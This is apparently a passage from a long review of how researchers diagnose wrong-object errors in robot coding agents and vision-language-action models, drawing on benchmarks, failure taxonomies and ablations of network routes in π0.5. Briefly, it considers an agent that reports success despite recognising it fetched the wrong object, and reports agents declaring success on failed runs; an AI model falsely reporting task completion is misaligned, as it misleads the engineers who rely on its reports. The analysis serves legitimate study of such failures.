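*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) withholds depth readings and leaves the agent to mark points in ordinary photographs. Supplied geometry tools turn these points into 3D estimates without checking that the agent chose the right ones. If the agent marked the Coke in one camera's image and the Pepsi in another's, the calculated position might not match either can, even though the log would contain a correct calculation.

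In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a workstation next to a real arm. Their system includes a program that finds patches of colour within a range the agent has to specify. If the agent sets the range for a blue cup so wide that the program returns a green one, an engineer could blame either the program's output or the range.

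Some agents still leave the physical contact to a VLA. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system in which the agent finds the object, moves the gripper to 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point, and then gives the VLA a short command such as "Pick up the stapler with the left arm". An engineer can check the gripper's position when the VLA takes over, but the VLA still has to match "stapler" to the image, as SayCan's arm policy had to do with the nouns in its commands.

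Fang and colleagues later retrained the VLA so that the agent could hand over the whole task at the start and step in only if something went wrong. This cut the cost of language-model calls by 41.3% without lowering the success rate. But the agent then no longer has to choose a position above the target first, so the engineer loses that check.

### 413 failures

Chu and colleagues also tested OpenRUA on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar tabletop tasks by swapping the objects' starting positions or rewriting the instructions. OpenRUA succeeded in 87.0% of 800 episodes. They then studied 413 failures from LIBERO-PRO, the CaP-X tasks and a set of simulated kitchen tasks called RoboCasa365.

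For each failure, they read the transcript and the files the agent had written. They also compared the success check, the simulator's rule for when a task is complete, with the final state the agent had measured. They then assigned each failure to one class, based on where the decisive error occurred.

| Class | What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent did what it took the instruction to mean, but the success check had an unstated requirement | 79 | 19% |
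| B | The success check contradicted the instruction | 19 | 5% |
| C | Time or turns ran out while the agent dealt with undocumented behaviour of the machine | 140 | 34% |
| D | The object or the force was beyond the robot's limits | 75 | 18% |
| E | The agent made an error in perception, control or waiting | 100 | 24% |

Classes A to C contain 238 failures, or 58%. Class E contains 46 control errors, 27 perception errors and 27 cases in which the agent wasted its budget waiting for programs or stopped while one was still running. Only about one failure in 15 is labeled a perception error, even though the agent wrote most of its own perception code. The perception errors include cases where the agent never looked for an object outside the camera's view, so probably fewer than 27 are wrong-object errors.

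Most of the apparent wrong-object errors on LIBERO-PRO may have come from the benchmark. One task had two identical moka pots and the instruction "put the left moka pot on the stove". In nine of the ten episodes, the success check required the other pot. In the episode that Chu and colleagues illustrate, the agent compared views from seven cameras to find the left pot and placed it 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner. A reader relying on the score would count nine referent errors, although the robot had moved the pot the instruction specified. By comparison, only three of the 104 LIBERO-PRO failures are labelled as perception failures.

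The OpenRUA agent made at least one real wrong-object error. It was instructed to put the alphabet soup and the cream cheese in a basket. It enlarged the image of a tomato can at the front but never inspected the blue soup can behind a milk carton. It put the tomato can and the cream cheese in the basket, checked that both were inside and reported success. The detector in CaP-X had returned a tomato sauce can when queried for alphabet soup, but OpenRUA has no detector, so its error can't be attributed to one. Chu and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to check the object's identity.

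Class A is harder to describe in terms of goals. In 14 episodes, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, while the success check required more than 140 mm. If the check defines the intended goal, the robot competently pursued a different one, and a prompt stating the 140 mm threshold might have fixed the problem. That would fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. But the instruction gave no distance, and a person might well have stopped at the same point. Chu and colleagues replayed demonstrations used to train other robots and found that the drawer typically ended 156 mm open, so a robot trained on them could have learned a convention that OpenRUA had to guess.

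Another 19 class A failures involved places rather than distances, because the region that counted as "in front of the stove" or "on the rack" differed from what the words suggest. These are referent errors if the success check defines the referent, but they may not be errors by the robot at all if the ordinary meaning of the words defines it.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They classified failures from only one model, assigned the classes by reading and recorded a confidence level for each. They could not decide whether five LIBERO-PRO episodes belonged in class A or had failed because a drawer was still slightly open, and counted them under A. Class C applies only when the readers identified no other decisive error, so its 140 failures could include a misperception that they overlooked.

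The results may not apply to other agents either. On the two hardest groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 72.5% of episodes with Opus 5 but only 24.0% with the smaller Sonnet 5. Chu and colleagues did not classify Sonnet 5's failures.

### One error, several labels

OpenRUA's classes overlap in some cases. Some of the kitchens had a tap with two hinges, only one of which counted towards the task. Chu and colleagues use this tap as an example of undocumented machine behaviour, in class C, but they also include the relevant hinge in class E, among the things the agent failed to perceive. Both classifications are reasonable, because the hinge was undocumented and the agent didn't find it.

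Failing to look for an object is similarly ambiguous. Chu and colleagues count it as a perception error when the target is outside the camera's view and the agent never searches for it. An engineer with a modular robot would more likely blame the planner for not moving the camera, since a detector cannot find an object that isn't in the image. In the case of the soup can behind the milk carton, one could say either that the agent failed to see the can or that it should have planned another look before settling for the tomatoes.

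Talwar and colleagues' experiments with a children's shape sorter could produce the same kind of dispute. The sorter has four holes, one each for round, rectangular, triangular and square blocks. The agent received written instructions for putting a cylinder in the round hole and had to work out how to insert the other blocks. Across all nine tasks with toys, it succeeded in 30 of 45 trials.

Suppose a coding agent takes the yellow rectangular block to the square hole. If the log contains a wrong measurement of the hole's sides, the error looks like misperception. If the agent never measured the hole and reused a position from the instructions for the cylinder, it made a faulty assumption. But it might have written "the rectangular hole is on the left" after viewing the image, without measuring anything. A reader could then call the error a misperception or an unchecked assumption, and the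 log wouldn't show which was right.

Automatic rules can make labels more consistent. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorts failures into ten categories by applying a fixed list of rules in order. The rules first check whether the robot ran out of steps or the simulation broke down, then whether the first error message contains certain keywords, and then whether a self-check stopped the program. If the program finished normally, the category depends on which part of the goal remained unmet.

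These rules give the same answer every time, but the categories mark where a failure became visible, which can be several actions after the decision that caused it. If a robot put the Pepsi where the Coke belonged without detecting the mistake, its program would finish with no error message. The rules would then record that the object was in the wrong place, even if the cause was a misread label. Unmet goals accounted for 47% of the failures in the study, and error messages for 36%.

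### Supplying the missing information

Ground-truth substitution could settle some of these disputes, but a coding agent has no single box to correct. On LIBERO-PRO, the agent typically opened 21 images and ran 21 measuring programs per episode. If an engineer corrected one position in its files, the agent might measure again and repeat its original mistake. A better test is to give the agent the correct information at the start and see how much its success rate improves.

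*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on physical puzzles, such as separating interlocked parts or passing a part through a narrow gap. Each of its 90 tasks has two versions. In the first, the agent can read the simulator's complete record of the scene and restart without limit. In the second, it has only camera images, depth readings and other sensor data, and gets a single attempt. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, solved 86% of the tasks in the first version and 43% in the second.

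To find out what the agent was missing, Wang, Lyu and colleagues chose 15 puzzles that it had solved with full access but failed with sensors alone. They gave it the objects' poses (positions and orientations), the exact shapes of the parts, or both.

| Information added | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24% | – |
| object poses | about 28% | 4 |
| part geometry | about 37% | 13 |
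| both | 60% | 36 |

Together, the two kinds of information helped about twice as much as their separate gains combined. This makes sense for a puzzle with a narrow gap, where the exact shape of a part is of limited use if the agent doesn't know where the part is. The 4-point gain from poses alone may be chance, though. In the main experiment, each agent tried every puzzle three times. If the same was true here, the percentages correspond to 11, 13, 17 and 27 successes in 45 attempts, so the poses alone would have produced two more successes.

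One way to divide the 36 points is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among partners. It averages what each partner adds over every order in which the partners could join. The following calculation uses rounded figures from the RoboARC paper but does not appear in it.

| Order | Added by poses | Added by geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Poses first | 4 | 36 − 4 = 32 |
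| Geometry first | 36 − 13 = 23 | 13 |
| Average | 13.5 | 22.5 |

Pose and geometry information add a total of 17 points when the agent gets each separately. The other 19 points appear only when it has both, and the Shapley value divides them equally because it treats the two kinds of information alike. The experiment contains no evidence for an equal split or any other, so the shares, which add up to 36, don't establish that missing poses caused 13.5 points of the failures and missing geometry the other 22.5.

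The Shapley shares can even be the same in opposite situations. Suppose a kitchen robot brings the Coke only if an engineer corrects both the target name and the labels on the boxes. Each repair then gets a share of one half. Each would also get one half if either repair were enough on its own. The engineer needs to know which situation applies, because fixing only the labels would achieve nothing in the first. The engineer can tell this from the table of success rates, but not from the shares.

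RoboARC's test also concerns geometry, not the meaning of words. Wang, Lyu and colleagues varied how much the agent knew about the parts' positions and shapes. A puzzle would count as failed if the agent confused a ring with the post it hung on, but the test was not designed to single out that mistake. Even with both kinds of information, the agent failed 40% of the time, so other problems remained.

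A similar test for the Coke and the Pepsi would have to separate recognition from measurement. An engineer could mark the Coke in the photograph without giving its position, or list the exact positions of both cans without saying which is which. If the agent fetched the Coke when given only the mark, it had probably confused the cans earlier. If it fetched the Coke when given only the unnamed positions, it had probably recognised the Coke but measured its position badly. A list that paired each name with a position would correct both errors, so an improvement would not show which one the agent had made.

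### What a transcript is evidence of

Coding agents leave far more text behind than earlier robots did, including notes, comments in programs and a final report, but this text is not always enough to establish what the agent took the target to be. In the soup episode, the final message was "Done — both objects are in the basket", which is consistent with three explanations. The agent may have misread the label on the tomato can, or it may never have read the label and assumed that the only can it had looked at was the soup. It may also have recognised the tomatoes and reported success anyway, though there is no evidence of that here. The first two explanations involve the right goal and a mistaken belief about the can, while the third would be much more worrying to a safety researcher.

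The rest of the record narrows this down. The coordinates show which can the agent sent the arm to, and the saved images show which can it had inspected, but neither shows what the agent recognised in the image. An engineer could give the enlarged image to the same model in a new session and ask what the can contains. If the model usually answered "alphabet soup", misreading would be the likely explanation. If it usually answered "tomatoes", the model could read the label, at least when asked directly. That would point to an unchecked assumption or a false report. The model might still have misread the label during the task, though, when its context also contained a long transcript.

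Researchers can also ask the agent about the goal before the robot moves. In one task from *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for learning from examples, an agent has to load four coloured blocks into a box in the order shown in a demonstration. The agent first answers a question about the rule. GPT-6 Astra usually answered correctly, and in the published example it also picked up the correct first block before it failed. *ICLWorld* concludes that the agent's weakness is execution rather than understanding.

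A correct answer to the question about the rule is good evidence against one kind of wrong goal, because the agent gives it before anything has gone wrong. But an agent can correctly answer "red, then blue" and still mistake an orange block for the red one. *ICLWorld* would count that as a failure of execution, the same category as dropping a block. Answering the question might also help the agent follow the rule, in which case its behaviour would be weaker evidence of what it does when nobody asks.

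*ICLWorld* also recorded how failed robot runs ended. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of them and declared success in 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 declared success in 56%, which *ICLWorld* interprets as misjudging the final state in the camera images. OpenRUA's failures on LIBERO-PRO suggest another possible explanation. All 59 failures in classes A and B ended with the agent reporting success by its own standard, and many of those reports were accurate by that standard. An agent can therefore falsely claim success because it misreads the image or because it has a different idea of what the task requires.

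Lyu and colleagues can at least compare an agent's claim with what happened, because CodeActionBench keeps its success check hidden from the agent. They also record whether the gripper reached the area around each relevant object. If the gripper reached the Coke but didn't lift it, the problem was probably the grasp. If it never came near the Coke, the agent may have chosen the wrong can or calculated the wrong position. These records come from the simulator, so they don't depend on what the agent wrote.

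None of this shows whether the written target influenced the motion. To test that, an engineer could pause an episode after the agent has saved a note of the positions of the Coke and the Pepsi, swap the two names in the note and let the agent continue. If the arm goes to the other can, the agent relied on the note. If the arm goes to the original can without the agent looking again, the note probably didn't determine the target. The result would be less clear if the agent took a new photograph, noticed the contradiction and corrected the note.

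## OpenVLA and π0 judged by behaviour alone

Unlike a coding agent, OpenVLA and π0, two VLAs from 2024, don't produce notes that an engineer can edit before the arm moves. Researchers have therefore often studied these models' wrong-object errors by changing the scene or the instruction and watching where the arm goes.

### From tokens to motion

OpenVLA and π0 first convert their inputs into tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for a small patch of the image or a piece of a word. The network then passes the tokens through many layers, each of which combines information from different tokens. The original OpenVLA then produces a movement one token at a time, as a language model produces text. In π0, a separate part called the action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes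 new images and starts again.

In Code as Policies, the detector has to return a box because the next function takes one as input. A VLA has no intermediate value that must identify the target, because its training only compares its movements with those of a human demonstrator. The network may compute where the Coke is, but it can spread that information over thousands of numbers, and it may not need the word "Coke" to compute it.

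Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, give a mathematical reason why a VLA might learn to do without the words:

I(movement; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side measures how much the instruction adds to what the image shows about the right movement, and the right side, which is the upper limit, measures how uncertain the instruction is given only the image. If every training scene comes with a single instruction, the limit is zero, and a policy that ignores the words can match the demonstrations as well as one that uses them. If ten instructions are equally common in the same scene, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the words has to guess which instruction was given.

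### Moving, replacing and removing the target

The test scenes in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, are almost identical to the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and ran each task 50 times. The *LIBERO PRO Webpage* lists the results for four suites of ten tasks each. The ranges below run from the worst suite average to the best.

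| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Instruction reworded, same meaning | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Objects moved | 0% | at most 2% | 8–38% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0% | 0% | at most 2% |

In that suite, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts on four tasks and never on the other six, so its 38% score doesn't mean that it found moved objects about a third of the time. OpenRUA's much higher score on LIBERO-PRO suggests that most of the tests are feasible. VLAs have also improved since. The model that Xu, Zhu and colleagues trained averaged 27% over the two harder changes, against 11% for π0.5.

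A success rate of zero does not show where the arm went, so Zhou and colleagues also include sample paths from a task in which the robot has to put salad dressing in a basket. The arm followed nearly the same path when they moved the dressing, replaced it with alphabet soup, removed it, or replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx". They do not name the model in these examples or count how often this happened.

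If the arm goes to the old position after the dressing has moved, the policy is probably not finding the named object and moving towards it. But if another object is in the old position, the video looks the same as if the policy had confused the two objects.

The soup test has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues interpret the grasp as a fixed movement, but a robot that looked for the dressing and chose the closest match would also have taken the soup. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a red block replaced a red apple. Policies often grasped the block, which the paper attributes to a combination of remembered positions and confusion about appearance. In new layouts, where remembered positions did not help, policies tended to grasp any prominent object within reach.

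The test without any dressing is more informative. The gripper closed on empty space, which counts against a simple confusion between two visible objects. It wasn't a near miss either, since the dressing was absent. The policy may have memorized the dressing's position or inferred it from the basket and the other objects. It may also have had no alternative to grasping, if none of its demonstrations showed an arm stopping without grasping anything.

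The arm went to the same place when the instruction was "xxx", which names no object, which suggests that the words did not select the target in that run. A meaningful instruction could still have an effect, because if the scene and the instruction are each enough to determine the movement, removing either one changes nothing. To find out which prevails, researchers have to make them conflict. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a test in which the instruction named a different object in the same scene. In nearly all runs, the models still carried out the original action on the original object.

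None of these results identifies the internal cause. The new word might have no effect on the values the network uses to compute the movement, or it might change them too little to redirect the arm, and the video would look the same in either case.

The results also don't show that these policies ignore language in general. In LIBERO's "goal" suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy that ignored the words could complete only about one in ten. OpenVLA completed 98%, both with the original instructions and with reworded ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this kind of stability to overfitting, but memorizing the scene can't explain it here, so the words must have helped select one of the ten practised tasks. When the instruction asked for a new task with familiar objects and actions, OpenVLA scored zero. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered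 instructions in this suite could make a policy carry out a different practised task. The salad dressing example comes from another suite, where the objects on the table can reveal the task.

π0 also responded to words in a test with three coloured cubes. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, asked it to pick up the red, green or blue one without training it on those tasks. With the cubes in shuffled positions, it succeeded 55%, 68% and 75% of the time. A policy that ignored the colour in the instruction would average at most a third.

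### Many instructions for one scene

In most LIBERO scenes, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) removed that possibility by writing several instructions for the same starting scene. They kept 40 original LIBERO tasks and added 59 new ones that differed only in what the instruction asked for. They tested π0.5 on each task 20 times, and it succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones.

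| What the new instruction changed | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 223/760 | 29.3% |
| Place to put it | 0/260 | 0% |
| Description of which bowl is meant | 11/100 | 11.0% |
| Action, such as opening a drawer | 19/60 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs "largely ignore" instructions. That fits the second row, where π0.5 never switched to the new place. But π0.5 completed 253 attempts at new tasks, all of which should have failed if it always performed the scene's original task. Its success with new objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeded when a new instruction resembled something in its training.

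They then trained π0.5 further. With 56 demonstrations of one new task, its success rate on that task rose from below 4% to 90%. With about 2,400 demonstrations of 16 new tasks, its success rate on those tasks fell from 26.2% before the training to 6.2% after.

This makes it harder to tell whether π0.5 has learned a wrong goal. It passes Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test on the single task, so its failure looks like goal misgeneralization. But as Hou and Zhao point out, with only one task to learn, it could memorize the movement and still ignore the words. The 90% is evidence that it can carry out the movement. The 16-task result suggests that it doesn't easily learn to choose among several objects according to the instruction, which is the ability in question.

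### A wrong choice or a failed grasp

*What Matters, When?* (2026) notes that a success rate alone cannot distinguish a robot that has lost a skill from one that applies the skill to the wrong object. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) therefore measured separately whether a policy picked up an object properly and whether it followed the instruction. In their harder tests, the picking skill of π0.5 and a smaller VLA held up much better than the models' ability to follow instructions.

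Xu, Zhu and colleagues report similar figures for π0.5 in a simulation where each scene contains four objects and the instruction names one at random. They scored instruction following and task completion separately. Subtracting the completion rate from the instruction-following rate roughly separates the trials where π0.5 followed the instruction but failed the task from those where it didn't follow the instruction, assuming that every completed task also counted as following the instruction.

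| Test scenes | Followed instruction | Completed task | Did not follow | Followed but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98% | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| New containers | 94% | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| New objects | 82% | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| New objects and surroundings | 62% | 50% | 38% | 12% |

With new objects and surroundings, π0.5's failures to follow the instruction rose from 2% to 38%, while failures after it had followed the instruction stayed between 8% and 14%. Almost all of the extra failures therefore came from the robot acting on the wrong thing. In examples from these tests, π0.5 took an object whose colour or shape resembled the target's. Confusion about appearance is therefore plausible, but a video doesn't show whether π0.5 misidentified the object or misinterpreted the unfamiliar name.

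The 98% also shows that π0.5 can use words to choose an object. Its training for this test included many layouts and target objects, so it couldn't infer the instruction from the scene alone.

### Three labels for one grasp

Human reviewers can watch failures and sort them by cause. Zhang and colleagues did this for 180 failures of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, and three other policies, including π0. They replayed the logs and videos and gave each failure one label, based on its earliest causal error. Grasping errors were the most common, at 32%. Three other categories matter for wrong-object errors:

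| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction adherence | 10% | acting on the wrong object, relation or order |
| Perception misalignment | 9% | errors in visual grounding or depth |
| Language grounding gaps | 6% | misinterpreting expressions in the command |

In one of their tasks, the robot has to put a sponge in a pot, with other objects nearby. Suppose it takes a toy donut instead. The failure fits instruction adherence because the robot acted on the wrong object. It also fits perception misalignment if the network mistook the donut for the sponge, or language grounding if the network linked the word "sponge" to the donut.

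These labels overlap because instruction adherence describes what the robot did, while the other two describe possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference by separating task-level from model-level failures, but they give each failure only one label, so it can't be counted under both what the robot did and a possible reason. Their earliest-error rule doesn't help with the donut, because the first departure from the ideal path is the moment the arm turns towards the donut, whatever the reason. They also warn that several symptoms can occur together, "making causal attribution challenging".

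The three categories add up to 25%, or about 45 failures, but the number of wrong-object errors among them is unknown. One of the four policies, ACT, doesn't take instructions and so cannot misread them. Including its failures probably lowers the share of language errors.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) avoids the overlap by using one label, "state mismatch", for errors in understanding the scene, linking the task to it and tracking what has happened. The donut case would fit this label easily, but the label would reveal even less about the cause.

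Xu, Zhu and colleagues used narrower labels in a real-robot test that put two tasks in one instruction. For example, the robot had to put a red tea bag in a box, close the box and then put a pepper on a blue plate. π0.5 failed all 20 trials, and the researchers attributed every failure to language. They classed 12 as task-identification failures, which include doing the wrong subtask or switching subtasks at the wrong time. They classed the other eight as within-task grounding failures, in which the robot was doing the right subtask but made an error involving the target.

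The test was chosen to be difficult in a particular way, so the 12 to 8 ratio doesn't describe π0.5 in general. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues gave π0.5 the two tasks one after the other, it did about as well as their own model. It also handled new wording, including instructions that swapped the objects between the tasks. The trouble came from combining the tasks in one instruction. All the objects were familiar, so an inability to recognise the pepper can't explain most of the failures.

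The criterion doesn't support treating the 12 as wrong goals and the eight as misperceptions. A robot can switch tasks at the wrong time because it misjudges whether the first one is finished. In another of their tests, π0.5 often stayed still when a different object was already in the container, and they suspect that it took the task to be complete. Such a mistake concerns the state of the scene, even if a reviewer classifies it as a task identification error. A within-task error could come from misreading the word "pepper" or from misidentifying an object in the image.

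The boundary between the two labels is also uncertain. In one failed trial, π0.5 put both the tea bag and the pepper in the box and stopped. Xu, Zhu and colleagues think it treated the whole instruction as one task. A reviewer could also say that it was still on the first subtask and added a wrong object, or that it had moved on to the second and chose the wrong place. To decide, the reviewer would have to know which subtask π0.5 was carrying out when it picked up the pepper, and its movements are consistent with both.

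## Looking inside π0.5 when the target has moved

When π0.5 closes its gripper on the wrong object, a video doesn't show whether the network had found the right one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this by moving the requested object in simulated LIBERO tasks and sorting the errors by where the gripper went. They then blocked connections inside the network to see which ones had sent the gripper there.

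### Scene or instruction

The tasks all have the form "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". In each task's demonstrations, the requested object always stood in the same spot, its training place. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed. If it first closed on the requested object, they counted a reach, even if the robot did not finish the task.

One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six VLAs closed the gripper at the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the training position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

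Two different habits could send the arm back. The scene resembles one in which the arm always went to that spot, and the instruction names an object that always stood there. To separate them, the researchers kept a scene unchanged and requested a different object in it. Suppose the scene comes from the soup task and the instruction now asks for the butter, which stands somewhere other than in its own demonstrations. The arm can then go to three places:

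- If it goes to the soup, it has followed a scene shortcut, doing what the scene's original task required.
- If it goes to the spot where the butter stood in training, it has followed an instruction shortcut.
- If it goes to the butter, it has found the requested object.

| Model | Episodes | Original task's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
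| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and two compact models, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, mostly followed the scene. The π models, including π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces movements as tokens, mostly followed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT can therefore fairly be described as ignoring language in this test, but π0 cannot, because the instruction determined where it went in nearly every episode. Even so, π0 never grasped the object the instruction named.

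The instruction shortcut still uses vision to guide the approach, so it is not a replay of stored coordinates either. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports nine trials in which two objects were swapped and also shifted slightly. Each time, π0.5 adjusted its path to the wrong object, which now occupied the requested object's old slot. Vision did not correct the choice of object.

### Where the object's name points

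A VLA's layers combine tokens through attention, which gives each token a weighted mix of other tokens. Researchers can read these weights. Zhang and colleagues measured how much weight the tokens for an object's name put on each patch of the main camera's image.

When a wine bottle was moved, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. Across nine moved objects, the object's patches received 6.4 times as much weight from its name as an average patch did. When the instruction named something else in the scene, the same patches received only 1.3 times the average. In π0, the object's patches received slightly less weight from its name than an average patch did. So π0.5 attended to the moved object, even though its arm usually went to the old place.

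π0 and π0.5 both start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention also shifts to a moved object. π0 had lost this pattern after its general robot training, before any LIBERO training, while π0.5 had kept it. So two policies built on the same model and trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations can make the same error for different reasons.

Attention alone is weak evidence of what a network uses, so the researchers intervened. Information about the right patches may reach the name's tokens without affecting the movement, much as the critic in CoinRun produced a readable value that didn't control the agent.

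### Cutting two routes

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes:

```
Image route:   instruction → image tokens → action tokens → motion
Direct route:  instruction → action tokens → motion
```

On the image route, the image tokens first take information from the instruction, which can mark the patches that show the soup. The action tokens, from which the network computes the movement, then take information from those patches. On the direct route, the action tokens take information from the instruction tokens. Zhang and colleagues cut a route by setting the attention weights of its connections to zero in every layer, without changing the picture or the instruction.

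If π0.5 located the moved object but did not use its location, cutting the image route would leave the number of reaches for the object unchanged. If the location guided the arm, the cut would reduce that number. If the direct route pulled the arm back to the training place, cutting that route would increase it.

In two of the five tasks, the moved object happened to be where another object had been during training, so the arm might go there only because it had learned to. The researchers excluded reaches in those tasks but kept all 200 episodes in the total. By this count, the unmodified π0.5 made 29 reaches.

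| Connections cut | Reaches to the moved object | First closes at the old place | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The 81 completed tasks exceed the 64 reaches because they include the two tasks in which reaches don't count. With those reaches included, the direct cut raises the total from 43 to 104.

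The image route evidently carried the information behind the 29 successful reaches, and the direct route interfered with it. The last row shows that the extra reaches after the direct cut also depended on the image route. With both routes cut, no words could influence the movement, yet the gripper still closed at one of the two familiar places in 160 of 200 episodes. The image alone can therefore bring the arm to a familiar place, so the direct route is not the only source of the error.

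In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes after the direct cut, because finding the soup and remembering its usual place lead to the same movement. Ordinary test scores therefore can't reveal the conflict.

The researchers also tested what the direct route carries. In the orange juice task, they had the action tokens attend to the instruction for another object while the image tokens still attended to the original one. The gripper went to the other object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes, up from none before the change. When they also blocked the image tokens from attending to any instruction, it went there in all 50.

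π0.5 never trained with these connections missing, so a cut might disrupt it simply by creating an unfamiliar internal state. That is a reasonable worry about the fall from 29 to 0. In a larger run in the original scenes, the image cut left 213 reaches in 250 episodes, and most of the 37 misses came from a single task, so it did not disable the policy in general. The rise from 29 to 64 is harder to dismiss, since random damage would rarely send the arm to the right object more often.

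The direct cut also shows that attention is weak evidence. It more than doubled the reaches but hardly changed the attention from the action tokens to the moved object.

Neither cut restored reaching in π0. With the direct route cut, the gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. With the image route cut, it closed at the other familiar place in 72 episodes, and in 31 of those it closed on the requested object. The object stood there in two of the five tasks, so about 29 of the 72 closes would have landed on it by chance if they were spread evenly over the tasks. π0 completed the task in 22 episodes this way, which would look like a repair if we counted only successes.

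### A correction built from the cuts

Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a method called Pathway-Separated Guidance. At each of the ten steps in which π0.5 turns random numbers into movements, the network computes a velocity v, the direction and amount by which to change the numbers. The method computes v twice more, each time with one set of connections blocked, and takes the differences:

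image effect = v − v(main-camera tokens cut off from object names)

direct effect = v − v(action tokens cut off from the instruction)

new v = v + a × image effect − b × direct effect

They set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies the first effect and removes the second. Here is an invented example in one dimension, where positive numbers point to the moved object. The original v is −0.4, so the arm is heading for the old place. Without the image effect, v would be −0.5, and without the direct effect it would be +0.1. The two effects are therefore +0.1 and −0.5, and the new velocity points to the moved object:

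−0.4 + 5 × 0.1 − 1 × (−0.5) = +0.6

An older kind of guidance amplifies the whole instruction. If v were 0 without any instruction, the instruction's total effect in this example would be −0.4, and doubling it would send the arm to the old place faster. This happened with the alphabet soup, where whole-instruction guidance cut reaches to the soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, and most of the gripper's first closes landed on the butter that had taken the soup's place.

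Over 500 episodes with ten moved objects, the unmodified π0.5 reached the object 22.0% of the time and completed 16.6% of the tasks. With the two effects separated, it reached the object 52.6% of the time and completed 40.8% of the tasks. The method required no retraining or information about the object's location. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose a and b partly on the same tasks. However, in the 280 episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that selection, the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

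The averages conceal large differences between objects:

| Moved object | Reached by π0.5 | Reached with guidance | New spot familiar from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange juice | 28% | 100% | no |
| Alphabet soup | 42% | 84% | no |
| Chocolate pudding | 0% | 48% | no |
| Salad dressing | 0% | 0% | no |
| Ketchup | 0% | 0% | no |
| Cream cheese | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Butter | 50% | 100% | yes |
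| Milk | 0% | 92% | yes |
| Tomato sauce | 0% | 2% | yes |
| BBQ sauce | 0% | 0% | yes |

The first five rows give clearer evidence, because habit can't explain reaches to an unfamiliar spot. Their average rose from 14.0% to 46.4%. The robot can also reach for the right object and still fail the task. With the orange juice, the gripper closed on the right object first in every episode, but the robot completed the task in only 14% of them.

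In another set of LIBERO scenes, π0.5 reached 24% of objects that had moved more than 30 cm, and guidance raised this to 50%. Replacing the image effect with a push towards the object's true position, which comes close to ground-truth substitution, raised the rate to 81%. Even then, task success was only 18%, so steering more accurately towards the object would not have been enough.

### Moving the target inside the network

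Cutting a connection shows that something passed through it, but not what. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) instead used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. They applied it to π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

Suppose an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers copy values from a donor run into this one and watch whether the planned path turns to the banana. What happens depends on what the copied values represent:

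| Difference in the donor run | Values represent the layout | Values represent the requested object | Values represent the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped and banana requested | turns | turns | stays |
| Only the request differs | stays | turns | turns |
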